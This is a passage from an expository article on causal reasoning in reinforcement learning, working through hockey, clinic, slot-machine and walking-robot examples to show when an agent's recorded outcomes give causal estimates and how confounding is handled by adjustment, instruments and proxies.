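# Causal structure in reinforcement learning: the effects of an agent's actions and the correlations in its data

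## Predicting reward and estimating the effect of an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act. The agent may be a game-playing program, a robot's controller or a system that chooses which advertisement to show. It takes an action, observes what follows and receives a number called the reward. Its task is to find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. Causal inference uses data, and assumptions about how the data arose, to work out what would happen if somebody changed something. Both fields deal with the effects of actions, but they developed with almost no contact, as Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee remark in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

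People who visit a doctor are ill more often than people who don't, so a visit is good evidence of illness, but keeping people away from the doctor does not make them healthier. In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) borrow this example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to distinguish how often an outcome accompanies an action from how often it would follow if someone took the action on purpose. An agent choosing an action needs to know what the action would bring about, but in a set of records it can only count how often actions and outcomes occurred together.

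### States, policies and returns

At each step of a reinforcement learning problem, the environment is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the environment produces a reward *r* and moves to a new state *s′*. The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state and a similar distribution for the reward. Both depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that one can always make this true by including the whole history in the state.

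A stronger assumption is that the agent observes the full state. A robot in a maze, for example, sees only the wall in front of it, and many places in the maze look the same. When the agent's observation leaves part of the state hidden, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, and the hidden part is where causal problems begin.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Following a policy through one episode (a game, say, or a trip through the maze) yields a sequence of rewards, and their sum is the return:

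G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17.

Since chance affects both the environment and often the policy, what an agent can aim for is the expected return. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state *s* under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. Q minus V is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. The Bellman equation ties these together by splitting the future into the next step and everything after it:

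Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the next states s′

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), summed over the actions a

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. The value of an action is this reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to.

Schulte and Poupart use one small example throughout their paper, an attack in a game such as hockey. The state records whether the attacking player is healthy, whether they are close to the goal, and whether the goalie is healthy. Each of these is true with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The player either shoots or does something else, such as passing, and a goal earns a reward of 1. In the example, the player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot goes in only if the player is healthy and close and the goalie is not healthy. A shot always ends the attack. After a pass, the team keeps the puck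 near the goal half the time and loses it the other half. Nobody's health changes during the attack, and rewards are not discounted.

Suppose the player is healthy and close but cannot tell how the goalie is feeling. Shooting scores if the goalie is unwell, so Q(shoot) = 1/2. The policy always shoots in this situation, so V is also 1/2. Passing earns no immediate reward and preserves the scoring chance half the time, so Q(pass) = 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The advantage of passing is −1/4, so the player is right to shoot.

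The agent usually has to estimate the probabilities in such a calculation, or estimate Q directly, from experience. In online learning, it acts in the environment while it learns, as the player does by taking shots and seeing which go in. In offline learning, it has a fixed set of records and cannot try anything, like a coach with a season's match data. The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy, and it may belong to the learner or to another agent.

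The notation does not mark this difference. P(s′ | s, a) is a conditional probability, the chance of *s′* among the cases in which *a* occurred in *s*, and the Bellman equation is the same whether the learner chose *a* or watched another agent do it.

### Causal graphs and interventions

Causal inference has a notation that does mark it. A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The arrows never form a loop. In the hockey example, arrows run from player health and closeness to the decision to shoot, and from player health, closeness, goalie health and the shot itself to the goal.

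A structural causal model adds an equation for every variable, saying how its direct causes and some independent noise produce it. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, the hockey model comes down to two equations and three coins:

Shoot = Health × Close

Score = Shoot × Health × Close × (1 − Goalie)

The coin tosses that set Health, Close and Goalie are the model's noise. They are its only source of randomness, so given their outcomes, the equations determine the rest.

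This is close to ordinary reinforcement learning. Engineers often write the next state of an environment as a fixed function of the current state, the action and a random input, and Murphy notes that causality researchers call this a structural equation model. An MDP has no equation for the action and leaves the agent to choose it. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that a structural causal model does include one, which describes how the action came about in the data, whether through a physician's prescribing habits, another agent's strategy or even gravity. In the hockey model, the equation for Shoot is the behaviour policy.

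An intervention, written do(a), replaces the equation that determines the action with a constant. On the graph, this deletes every arrow into the action and leaves all the other arrows alone. If a coach orders a shot, the player's health no longer affects whether the player shoots. The order doesn't change the player's health, though, so health still affects whether the shot goes in.

The same operation can be written in terms of probabilities. In a causal graph, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor per variable, the probability of that variable given its direct causes. To get the probabilities under do(a), we remove the action's factor, set the action to *a*, and keep the other factors. Conditioning on *a* instead keeps every factor and selects the cases in which *a* happened, along with whatever led to it. In the doctor example, P(ill | visit) is high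 because people go to the doctor when they are ill. Under do(visit), illness no longer affects who visits, so P(ill | do(visit)) equals P(ill), the rate in the population.

A confounder is an unobserved common cause of an action and its outcome. For example, a player's health affects both whether they shoot and whether they score. The player knows their own health but the coach doesn't, so it is a confounder only for the coach.

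### The shot the coach saw and the shot the coach ordered

The coach wants to know how good a shot from close range is. The match data record where each player was, whether they shot and whether they scored, but not anyone's health.

Given that a player is close to the goal, two coins are still undecided, and they can land in four equally likely ways.

| Player | Goalie | Left to decide | Ordered to shoot |
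|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Unwell | Shoots and scores | Shoots and scores |
| Healthy | Healthy | Shoots and misses | Shoots and misses |
| Unwell | Unwell | Does not shoot | Shoots and misses |
| Unwell | Healthy | Does not shoot | Shoots and misses |

When players decide for themselves, shots occur only in the top two rows, and one of those two ends in a goal. Written out with all three coins, a player is healthy and close, and therefore shoots, with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. For a goal the goalie must also be unwell, which makes 1/8. So

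P(score | close, shoot) = (1/8) ÷ (1/4) = 1/2.

Now the coach orders a shot from close range. The equation for Shoot becomes Shoot = 1, the arrows from health and closeness into the shot disappear, and the player shoots in all four rows. Only the top row gives a goal. The player must be healthy and the goalie unwell, and the order has no influence on either:

P(score | close, do(shoot)) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

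The two calculations use the same scoring rule and the same coins, and differ only in the probability that the player is healthy. That probability is 1 among players seen shooting, because only healthy players shoot in this model, but it stays at 1/2 among players told to shoot. The observed rate therefore attributes to the shot some of the effect of the shooters' health.

Schulte and Poupart turn this into a story in the slides of a talk, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning*. The coach of the Vancouver Canucks studies the Edmonton Oilers, sees that half their close-range shots go in, and tells the Canucks to shoot whenever they get close. They score on a quarter of those shots, and the coach concludes that the Canucks are worse players. The conclusion is wrong, since players of equal ability would produce the same drop. The table also shows that players in this model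 score on one in four occasions when they are close to the goal, with or without the order. The order doubles the number of shots, but the extra shots all come from players who cannot score.

More matches would not have helped the coach. Schulte and Poupart also work out a variant in which health affects whether a player shoots but not whether the shot goes in. (One formula in the paper also leaves health out of the scoring rule, but the description beside it and the figure of a quarter both require health to be included.) In the variant, an ordered shot succeeds half the time, the same as an observed one. Yet the coach's records would be identical in both versions, with the same share of players close to goal, the same share of them shooting, and half of the shots going in. Because only healthy players ever shoot, the coach can't learn from the records how often an unwell player would score.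 To tell whether an ordered shot would succeed a quarter or half of the time, the coach has to know or assume something from outside the records about whether health affects scoring.

The error also affects values computed with the Bellman equation. The coach cannot use a rule that depends on health, but could use the rule "when close, shoot half the time", which matches how often players in the records shoot from there. Let V be the value of being close to the goal under that rule, and *q* the chance that a shot scores. Half the time the player shoots, and half the time they pass, after which the team is still close to the goal with probability 1/2, so V = q/2 + V/4. The observed rate, q = 1/2, gives V = 1/3, while the rate for ordered shots, q = 1/4, gives V = 1/6. Using the observed rate therefore doubles the policy's estimated value, and the calculation itself doesn't reveal the error.

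In this example the mistake inflates a number but doesn't change the best choice, since the coach still does better to order a shot than a pass. In other cases it can do more harm. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic with two treatments, where a patient's age determines both what the physician prescribes and whether the patient recovers. Age is rescaled so that patients are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Patients aged 0.8 and over get treatment 0, and everybody else gets treatment 1. Treatment 0 cures anyone younger than 0.4, while treatment 1 cures only those below some lower age, say 0.3. So 40% of patients would recover if the clinic gave everyone treatment 0, against 30% if it gave everyone treatment 1.

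In the records, however, treatment 1 looks better. Treatment 0 went only to the oldest fifth of the patients, none of whom it could cure, so its recorded recovery rate is zero. Treatment 1 went to the younger four-fifths, and 0.3/0.8 of them, or 37.5%, recovered. An agent that chose the treatment with the higher recorded recovery rate would choose the worse treatment for everybody, and would grow more confident in that choice with every additional patient.

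### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl arranges questions like these in a hierarchy by what it takes to answer them. Bareinboim and colleagues label its levels seeing, doing and imagining, and the hockey model has an example of each.

Seeing covers questions about which things occur together. For example, the match data are enough to show that 1/2 of shots from close range lead to a goal.

Doing covers the effects of interventions, such as how likely a goal is if the coach orders a shot from close range. For the coach's players, that probability is 1/4. Finding it requires either an experiment in which someone gives the order or a causal graph with enough of its probabilities specified.

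Imagining covers counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. For example, would a player who was close to the goal and did not shoot have scored if they had shot? Answering this requires the full structural causal model and takes three steps. First, we use what actually happened to update our beliefs about the noise. Here, a player who was close and did not shoot must have been unwell, so Health = 0. Second, we intervene by replacing the equation for the shot with Shoot = 1. Third, we run the equations forward with the updated noise, which gives Score = 1 × 0 × 1 × (1 − Goalie) = 0, so the player would certainly have missed.

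A shot from the same spot therefore has a success rate of a half, a quarter or zero, depending on whether the question is observational, interventional or counterfactual. The counterfactual rate is lower than the interventional rate because it concerns a player who chose to hold back, which suggests that the player was not healthy. The interventional rate covers every player near the goal, healthy or not.

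Schulte and Poupart divide counterfactuals further by whether the outcome is known. A what-if question, like the one just answered, uses the player's decision but not the outcome, while a hindsight question uses both. Suppose a player known to be healthy and close passes the puck, and the team scores a moment later. The goal shows that the goalie was unwell, so a shot would certainly have gone in. Before the goal, the probability that a shot would have gone in was only 1/2. Hindsight comes too late to guide the decision it concerns. Schulte and Poupart say in their slides that it is unclear what an agent would use it for, though they mention one proposal, which is to generate imaginary experience as extra training data.

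Choosing an action requires reasoning at the level of doing. An agent needs P(reward | s, do(a)), where *s* is whatever it can observe, but standard reinforcement learning methods estimate P(reward | s, a). The coach's mistake is to use the second in place of the first. A player who learns from their own shots, and who knows whether they were healthy at the time, can make the same substitution and get the right answer. For example, both probabilities are 1/2 for a healthy player close to the goal. Schulte and Poupart (2025), in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, the journal version of their paper, trace the difference between the coach and the player to whether the learner could itself have carried out the behaviour policy. Their argument addresses when an agent may use the reward that followed an action in its records to estimate the reward that taking the action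 would bring. Any agent learning from data faces this question, whether or not its designers have thought about causes.

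## When an agent's own experience gives causal estimates

Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own actions can get causal answers by counting outcomes, even if nobody gives it a causal graph. Causes come before effects, so a reward can't have brought about the action that preceded it. The observed link between an action and a later reward can then differ from the action's causal effect only if some unobserved factor influenced both. An agent that acts only on its own observations has observed everything that influenced its actions, so no such factor exists and the agent's conditional probabilities are causal. Schulte and Poupart suspect that many reinforcement learning researchers already believe something similar, and they set out to find exactly when it is true.

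### Time order and common causes

When an action and an outcome tend to occur together, the action may cause the outcome, the outcome may cause the action, as illness causes the visit in the doctor example, or something else may cause both. In reinforcement learning data, the reward and the next state always come after the action, so they cannot have caused it.

An agent's own experience gives causal estimates only if the time steps are short enough to separate a cause from its effect. Schulte and Poupart discuss a driving example from de Haan and colleagues' work on imitation, in which the driver's braking and the car's own brake light are recorded in the same time step. The light then looks like part of the situation the driver was reacting to, although the driver switched it on by braking. A learner that treats the light as part of the state is conditioning on an effect of the action.

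Schulte and Poupart are nearly right that, once time order has excluded reverse causation, a conditional probability is causal unless an unobserved common cause lies behind the action and the outcome. Conditioning on a third variable can create another exception. Suppose two coins are tossed. An agent acts if the first lands heads, and a reward arrives if the second does. A learner sees neither coin, but its data include whether at least one landed heads. Among the cases with at least one head, the reward arrives half the time when the agent acts and every time when it doesn't, because the second coin must then be heads. Acting appears to halve the chance of a reward, though it has no effect, and neither coin influences both the action and the reward.

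As with a common cause, the remedy is for the learner to observe whatever drove the action, which here is the first coin. Schulte and Poupart's formal result uses this condition, so the extra possibility does not undermine their argument.

### Why it is enough to observe the causes of an action

Let A be the action, let Y be any outcome, and let X be the variables whose values the learner knows. Schulte and Poupart's lemma is that if X includes every direct cause of A, then

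P(y | x, do(a)) = P(y | x, a).

The proof relies on the fact that do(a) removes only the action's own factor from the joint distribution. Write *u* for the values of all the variables that are not in X or Y and are not the action. Then

P(u, y, x, a) = P(a | direct causes of A) × P(u, y, x | do(a)).

To get the conditional probability of *y*, we add up the cases in which *y* occurs and divide by all the cases that agree with what the learner knows:

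P(y | x, a) = Σ P(u, y, x, a) ÷ Σ P(u, y′, x, a)

The numerator sums over *u*, and the denominator sums over *u* and every possible outcome *y′*. Substituting the previous equation gives every term in both sums the factor P(a | direct causes of A). This factor is the same in every term because all the direct causes belong to X, which is fixed at *x*, so it cancels. The remaining ratio contains only probabilities under do(a) and equals P(y | x, do(a)).

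If a direct cause is missing from X, it is part of *u*. The factor in the proof then changes from term to term and gives more weight to the cases in which the hidden cause favoured the action. For the hockey coach, who couldn't see the players' health, the factor was 1 for healthy players and 0 for unwell ones.

The learner doesn't have to see the whole state. The goalie's health affects whether a shot goes in, but the player's decision doesn't depend on it, so a player who can't observe it still estimates the average result of a shot correctly. Hidden causes of the action are also harmless if they affect nothing else. Many agents use a random number generator to choose between actions, and nobody needs to record its output, because it affects the reward only through the action. A randomised medical trial relies on the same fact when it assigns the drug by coin toss.

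Cancelling the factor requires it to be greater than zero, which means the agent must sometimes take action *a* in situation *x*. If it never does, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the records contain no success rate for that action in that situation.

If the learner knows all the direct causes, the lemma applies to the next state as well as the reward, so Schulte and Poupart extend it to action values. The Bellman equation uses only the probabilities of the next state and the reward, along with the learner's own policy, so replacing *a* with do(a) throughout leaves Q unchanged. They also prove a similar result for what-if counterfactuals. It holds because an agent that knows what led to its choice, unlike the hockey coach, learns nothing more about the situation from the choice itself.

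Bareinboim (2020), in the tutorial *Towards Causal Reinforcement Learning (CRL)*, reaches the same conclusion about online learning with a shorter argument. Bareinboim treats an online agent as an experimenter whose policy replaces the usual causes of the action, which removes any arrow from a hidden confounder to the action. The agent's data therefore consist of interventions and their results from the start. Schulte and Poupart also explain why data can be causal even when nobody intervened, since an arrow into the action does not confound the estimate if the learner knows the value of the variable it comes from.

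### Could the learner have carried out the policy?

In their preprint, Schulte and Poupart asked whether the learner and the behaviour policy had the same observations. In the journal version, they asked whether the learner could execute the behaviour policy itself, which it could if its observations included all those that the behaviour policy used. This slightly broader test is better because a learner that sees more than the agent it is learning from has all the information the lemma requires. For example, a coach with the players' medical records could carry out the rule "shoot when healthy and close".

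To pass this test, a learner needs the policy's inputs, but it doesn't need to know the policy's rule or aim to follow it. The preprint formally defines a policy as executable if, given the learner's observations and past actions, the hidden part of the state doesn't help predict the next action. This definition doesn't depend on how well the policy performs.

On-policy learning, in which an agent evaluates the same policy that it uses to act, trivially meets this condition. Schulte and Poupart quote a remark by Schölkopf and colleagues that on-policy learning estimates the effects of interventions directly, and ask in their slides whether this is true only of on-policy learning. It can also be true when an agent tries actions that its current best policy wouldn't recommend. In the common ε-greedy method, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise follows its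 current best policy. The ε-greedy policy differs from the current best policy, but both depend on the same observations, so the agent can execute either.

The same reasoning covers a replay buffer, a store of past experience that an agent reuses for training. The buffer mixes data from many earlier versions of the policy. The current agent could execute all of them, provided that its sensors haven't changed, so the recorded rewards and next states still give causal estimates. The old returns may not match the current policy's, because they depend on what the earlier versions did next. Algorithms therefore often take only the immediate reward and next state from the buffer and estimate that state's value under the current policy.

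Data from an agent's own experience can be confounded if they leave out a memory that the agent acted on. Suppose a sign at the entrance to a maze tells a robot whether to turn left or right for a reward, and each is equally likely. The sign is out of view by the time the robot reaches the junction, but the robot remembers it and always turns the correct way. If the buffer contains only the view at the junction, the turn and the reward, then every left turn in it earned the reward, and the robot will conclude that turning left always earns the reward. A robot that turned left regardless of the sign would get the reward half the time. Schulte and Poupart's theorems avoid this problem by conditioning on the agent's current observation and on its beliefs, which summarise its past observations.

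Some offline learning also passes the test. Schulte and Poupart's example is AlphaGo, a Go program that first learned from a fixed set of games between human masters and then improved by playing against itself. Go has no hidden information, so the learner sees the same board the master saw and could in principle have executed the master's policy.

The argument that the whole board is visible is convincing for the immediate result of a move, which the rules and the board determine, but less convincing for who wins. Strong players choose different moves from weak ones and also play better afterwards, so a move may have a high winning rate partly because strong players tend to choose it. The board doesn't show how strong the players are. A learner estimating winning rates from a mixture of players' games would need to know their strength or work out the value of later positions under a single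 policy. AlphaGo's first stage avoided this problem because it used the human games to predict moves.

The test fails most clearly with partially observed offline data. Schulte and Poupart adapt a driving example from Zhang and colleagues, in which a driver brakes when the tail lights of the car in front come on. A system that learns by driving sees those lights, but a system that learns from drone footage sees only where the cars are, so it couldn't follow the rule "brake when the light ahead comes on". Because the light influences the driver's braking and also reflects something about the danger ahead, the system can't separate the light's role from that of the braking using the footage alone. The same problem can arise whenever a learner imitates a demonstrator who has better sensors.

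A policy can fail the test without causing any error, as in the variant of the hockey example where health affects who shoots but not who scores. The learner usually can't tell from the records whether a failure causes error, so it needs either further assumptions or one of the methods for learning from confounded data.

Briglia (2026), in *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observes that reinforcement learning has succeeded mainly with full observability, on-policy interaction and online learning. Schulte and Poupart list the same settings. This overlap helps explain how the field got so far without a separate notation for interventions, but it should not be given much weight because these settings are also easier in several other ways.

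### A gambler who does not know why

The most doubtful premise is that an agent has observed the causes of its own actions, since people often haven't. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino that exploits this with two slot machines. Choosing repeatedly between the machines is a bandit problem, which is reinforcement learning reduced to a single repeated choice. The casino has discovered that a gambler's choice depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking, although gamblers are unaware of this. The machines detect drunkenness and adjust the chance of winning accordingly.

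| Gambler | Lights | Inclined to play | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Off | Machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The four situations are equally likely. Gamblers who follow their inclination get the lower chance in every row, and win on average

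(0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20) ÷ 4 = 0.15.

The law in this story requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. To check, inspectors pay randomly chosen visitors to play a machine picked at random. Machine 1 then pays out at a rate of

(0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) ÷ 4 = 0.30,

and the four chances for machine 2 have the same average. The casino passes the inspection while paying its ordinary customers half the legal minimum. A gambler who always did the opposite of what they felt like doing would do much better:

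(0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40) ÷ 4 = 0.45.

A gambler who always follows their inclination and records the machine and winnings from each play will find a success rate of 0.15 for each machine. If they chose between the machines by coin toss instead, their success rate would be 0.30 on either one. The conditional probability therefore differs from the causal one, even though the gambler is learning online from personal experience. The difference arises because drink and blinking lights influence both the choice and the payout, and the gambler records neither.

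Someone with the diary and the inspectors' results could calculate the third rate without trying it. Half of all visitors are inclined towards machine 1, and they win 0.15 of the time when they play it. Let *q* be the rate at which machine 1 would pay the other half, who are inclined towards machine 2. The inspectors sent both groups to the machine regardless of inclination, so 0.30 = ½ × 0.15 + ½ × *q*, which gives *q* = 0.45. With three or more machines, this kind of equation has more than one unknown. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore propose measuring the rates directly by interrupting gamblers just before they play, noting which machine they were going to choose, and assigning them a machine at random.

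The resulting rule is to choose the machine that pays best for people with the same inclination. Bareinboim and colleagues call it the regret decision criterion and treat it as counterfactual reasoning, because it depends on what would happen if somebody about to play one machine played the other.

They tested it in simulations of 1,000 plays each, averaged over 1,000 runs. Their baseline was Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that plays each machine with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. They measured regret, which is how much less an algorithm won than a player who knew about the drink and the lights and always chose the better machine. The algorithm that ignored the gambler's inclination had a regret of 150.47, almost exactly the regret expected from tossing a coin, which is 1,000 × (0.45 − 0.30) = 150.

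That algorithm's problem was different from the diary-keeper's. Because it chose the machines itself, drink and lights did not influence its choices, and its estimate of 0.30 for each machine would be a correct causal effect. But the two effects are equal, and the algorithm lacked the information it needed to determine when to prefer one machine to the other.

Bareinboim and colleagues also ran a version that treated the inclination as one more observation, and regret fell to 11.03. Their causal algorithm, which started with the known success rates for following one's inclination and gave extra weight to whichever machine looked better, reduced it to 0.94. They repeated the comparison with payouts under which machine 1 did far better among people choosing freely (0.40 against 0.15) but slightly worse under random assignment (0.35 against 0.375). The regrets were 83.56 for the algorithm that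 ignored inclination, 13.39 for the one that observed it and 4.71 for the causal one.

In both experiments, roughly nine-tenths of the improvement came from recording the inclination. This supports the obvious reply to the casino example, that recording the inclination restores the ordinary case. Suppose the gambler notes their inclination and then decides what to do, perhaps with the help of a coin. Drink and lights can influence the decision only through the inclination. The gambler has therefore observed every direct cause of the decision except the coin, which affects nothing else, so the lemma applies. The gambler still does not know whether they are drunk, and 0.45 is an average over drunk and sober, but it is the correct average for someone who knows only their own inclination.

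The rest of the improvement doesn't count against this reply. The causal algorithm started with data about gamblers who followed their inclinations, while the version that only observed the inclination didn't use those data. It could have, because the observed success rate is already correct for a gambler who plays the machine they were inclined to play.

Bareinboim and colleagues disagree that this is just the usual bandit problem with an additional input. They point out that not every variable is safe to condition on, and that deciding which ones are requires some understanding of how the data arose. They are right in general, as the brake light example shows. But they also say that the inclination is safe to condition on, so their point gives no reason to treat this case as an exception to the lemma.

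Schulte and Poupart also reply that artificial agents differ from people. They accept that people can be unaware of what causes their intentions, and think this raises deep questions about free will. But a computer program's interface specifies what inputs it can receive, and these inputs cause its outputs. An online learner has access to the program that is acting, so it is unlikely to be in the gambler's position.

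That seems right, but it concerns what the learner could find out, and the maze robot also had access to its own memory. Its designers left that memory out of the buffer. For a program, the premise is best understood as a requirement that its builder give the part that learns everything the part that acts is using. When a person makes the initial choice, nobody can fully meet this requirement, and asking the person what they were about to do is a practical substitute. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl compare the gamblers to physicians who prescribe on a gut feeling, which may reflect things about the patient that never reach the records. In their 2026 introduction to the field, Bareinboim and colleagues develop the idea into a general class of policies that take the agent's intended action into account, and they consider how much autonomy an agent should give up for better results.

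### What an agent's own data leave open

Even an agent that records every cause of its actions usually can't work out what would have happened on a past occasion if it had acted differently, given how that occasion turned out. Imagine a slot machine with two levers that secretly tosses a fair coin before each play. In one design, both levers win on heads and lose on tails. In another, only the left lever wins on heads, and only the right lever wins on tails.

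In either design, each lever wins half the time, however the gambler chooses between them. If the gambler pulls the left lever and wins, the right lever would certainly have won too in the first design and certainly have lost in the second. But the gambler can pull only one lever per toss, and so can't tell the two designs apart by playing, however many times they play.

This is an instance of a general theorem in Bareinboim's tutorial, which says that for almost every structural causal model, the results of interventions don't determine all the counterfactuals. Schulte and Poupart could answer hindsight questions in their hockey example only because they had written down the equations. To answer such questions, an agent needs the equations, or some assumptions about them, in addition to its own experience. It doesn't need them to choose a lever, since both levers win half the time under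 either design. The equations may still help in training. Schulte and Poupart cite experiments by Sun and colleagues in which imaginary experience generated this way helped an agent learn faster.

The other gap concerns actions that the agent never takes. A hockey player who always shoots when healthy and close has no experience of passing in that situation. Even if the player knows exactly why they shot each time, they have no data for estimating the effect of a pass. A neural network trained on the player's experience would still produce a value for passing, but it would be extrapolating from other situations, and the lemma gives no reason to trust the result.

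Exploration solves this by making the agent sometimes take actions it estimates to be worse. With two actions and ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy player would pass on one in twenty such occasions, because it chooses at random a tenth of the time and half of those choices are passes. That is tolerable in a game but much less so for a physician or a driver, who would have to harm people deliberately to try every action in every situation. Bareinboim lists the cost of experiments, or their impossibility, as the main drawback of online learning.

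The lemma establishes that the agent has the right estimate for the effect of its action, given what it observed. It doesn't guarantee that the parts of the state the agent uses to predict reward cause that reward. Some may only be correlated with it, and a policy that relies on such a feature can fail when the correlation ends, even though the agent learned the policy online.

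## Learning from another agent's records when some causes are hidden

People and programs often act on information that their records leave out. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) give the examples of clinicians, who take account of how a patient looks and talks, and even automated systems at technology companies, which use inputs that nobody logs. They conclude that when the behaviour policy is unknown, its decisions almost always depend on something unrecorded that also affects the results. A learner with such records is in the hockey coach's position, and it usually has to get a whole sequence of decisions right.

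### Decision processes with a hidden cause

The usual model is a Markov decision process with unobserved confounders, or confounded MDP. At each step the environment draws a hidden value *u* at random, independently of earlier draws, and three equations do the rest:

a = f_A(s, u)

r = f_R(s, a, u)

s′ = f_S(s, a, u)

The first equation is the behaviour policy, which responds to *u*. The records contain the state, action, reward and next state but not *u*. A learner that later acts for itself replaces the first equation with its own policy, which can depend only on *s*. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare the expected reward it needs with the one it can count:

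E[r | s, do(a)] = Σ E[r | s, a, u] P(u | s), summed over *u*

E[r | s, a] = Σ E[r | s, a, u] P(u | s, a), summed over *u*

The formulas differ only in their weights. As in the coach's records, the second gives more weight to the values of *u* that led to the action, and the same weighting affects the probabilities of the next state.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) illustrates the model with a robot walking down a hallway. At each moment the robot takes a small step or a big one. If it is stable, a small step moves it forward and keeps it stable, while a big step makes it unstable and doesn't move it forward. If it is unstable, a hidden coin toss determines which step size will restore its balance. The right size moves it forward, makes it stable and gives a reward of 1, while the wrong size leaves it unstable and gives a reward of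 −1.

A competent demonstrator can feel which step is needed and always takes it, so in its records every big step taken while unstable earned 1. An incompetent demonstrator always takes the wrong step, so in its records the same action always earned −1. A robot that can't sense the coin would earn an average of 0 from that action, because it would gain 1 half the time and lose 1 the other half.

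Q-learning, a standard algorithm, goes through the records one at a time and moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], with the maximum over next actions *a′*

The estimate settles when it equals the average target among the records in which *a* was taken in *s*. Q-learning therefore solves the Bellman equation for the recorded probabilities, P(s′ | s, a) and E[r | s, a], whether or not these are causal. From the competent demonstrator's records, it estimates that a big step taken while unstable brings an immediate reward of 1. More records would make this estimate more certain without correcting it, because they too would come from a demonstrator who could feel the coin.

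The error then affects the estimated values. Suppose the goal is ten places away and rewards are undiscounted. The competent demonstrator's records give a value of 10 whether the robot starts stable or not, so balance seems to make no difference. Under the stated rules, a robot that can't sense the coin can also collect 10 by taking small steps if it starts stable, but it averages only 9 if it starts unstable. (Li and colleagues print 5.5 and 5.0 for these two values, which don't follow from their rules but are in the same order.) The incompetent demonstrator's records are even more misleading, because they give about −42 for starting stable and −23 for starting unstable, which makes balance look harmful.

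### Adjustment, instruments and proxies

The simplest remedy is to record the common causes. If the variables *z* in the records include everything that confounds the action with its result, the learner can use Pearl's back-door adjustment:

P(r | s, do(a)) = Σ P(r | s, a, z) P(z | s), summed over *z*

This adjustment estimates the result separately for each value of *z*, then averages the estimates according to how common each value is in the whole population. Suppose the hockey coach obtains the players' medical notes, and a fifth of the unwell players near the goal shoot anyway. Healthy players then take five-sixths of the recorded shots, and 5/12 of all recorded shots go in. Adjustment weights healthy and unwell players equally, which gives the right answer, 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4. In the original example, unwell players never shoot, so there is no data for estimating the second term,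 and even perfect medical notes wouldn't be enough.

If the common cause is missing, an instrument may help. This is a recorded variable that makes the action more or less likely but has no other connection with the outcome. For an instrument *z* with values 0 and 1, the basic estimate is the extra reward per extra action:

effect of *a* = (E[r | z = 1] − E[r | z = 0]) ÷ (P(a | z = 1) − P(a | z = 0))

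Suppose a sponsor pays players for each shot on nights picked at random, and half of the unwell players near the goal shoot for the money. The share of close players who shoot rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The share who score stays at 1/4, because unwell players always miss, so the estimated effect is 0. That is correct for the players who shot only because of the money, but ordering every close player to shoot would produce a goal 1/4 of the time. The formula gives the average effect for everybody only under a further assumption, such as that the action affects everybody equally. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) extends instruments from single choices to policies that make a sequence of decisions.

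Proxies are noisy measurements of the hidden cause. The method uses two of them, *w* and *z*. Once the hidden cause is held fixed, *w* must be unrelated to both the action and *z*, and *z* must tell us nothing more about the reward of a given action. The learner looks for a function *h* such that, for every value of *z*,

E[r | s, a, z] = E[h(w, a) | s, a, z]

and then averages it over the whole population:

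E[r | s, do(a)] = E[h(w, a) | s]

For the coach, *w* might be skating speed and *z* a fitness score from before the match. Suppose again that a fifth of the unwell players shoot, and that 80% of healthy players skate fast but only 20% of unwell ones do. The function for a shot is then 2/3 for fast skaters and −1/6 for slow ones. It averages 1/2 among healthy players and 0 among unwell ones, which are their true scoring rates. Its average over everyone near the goal is 1/4. The coach can find the function's two values without knowing anybody's health, because shooters with high and low fitness scores include different proportions of healthy players and so give two different equations. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) develops a method of this kind for sequences of decisions.

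### Limiting how strong the hidden cause can be

Often nobody has measured the confounder, and no instrument or good proxy exists. The learner can then assume a limit on how much the confounder influenced the decisions and calculate a range of possible answers.

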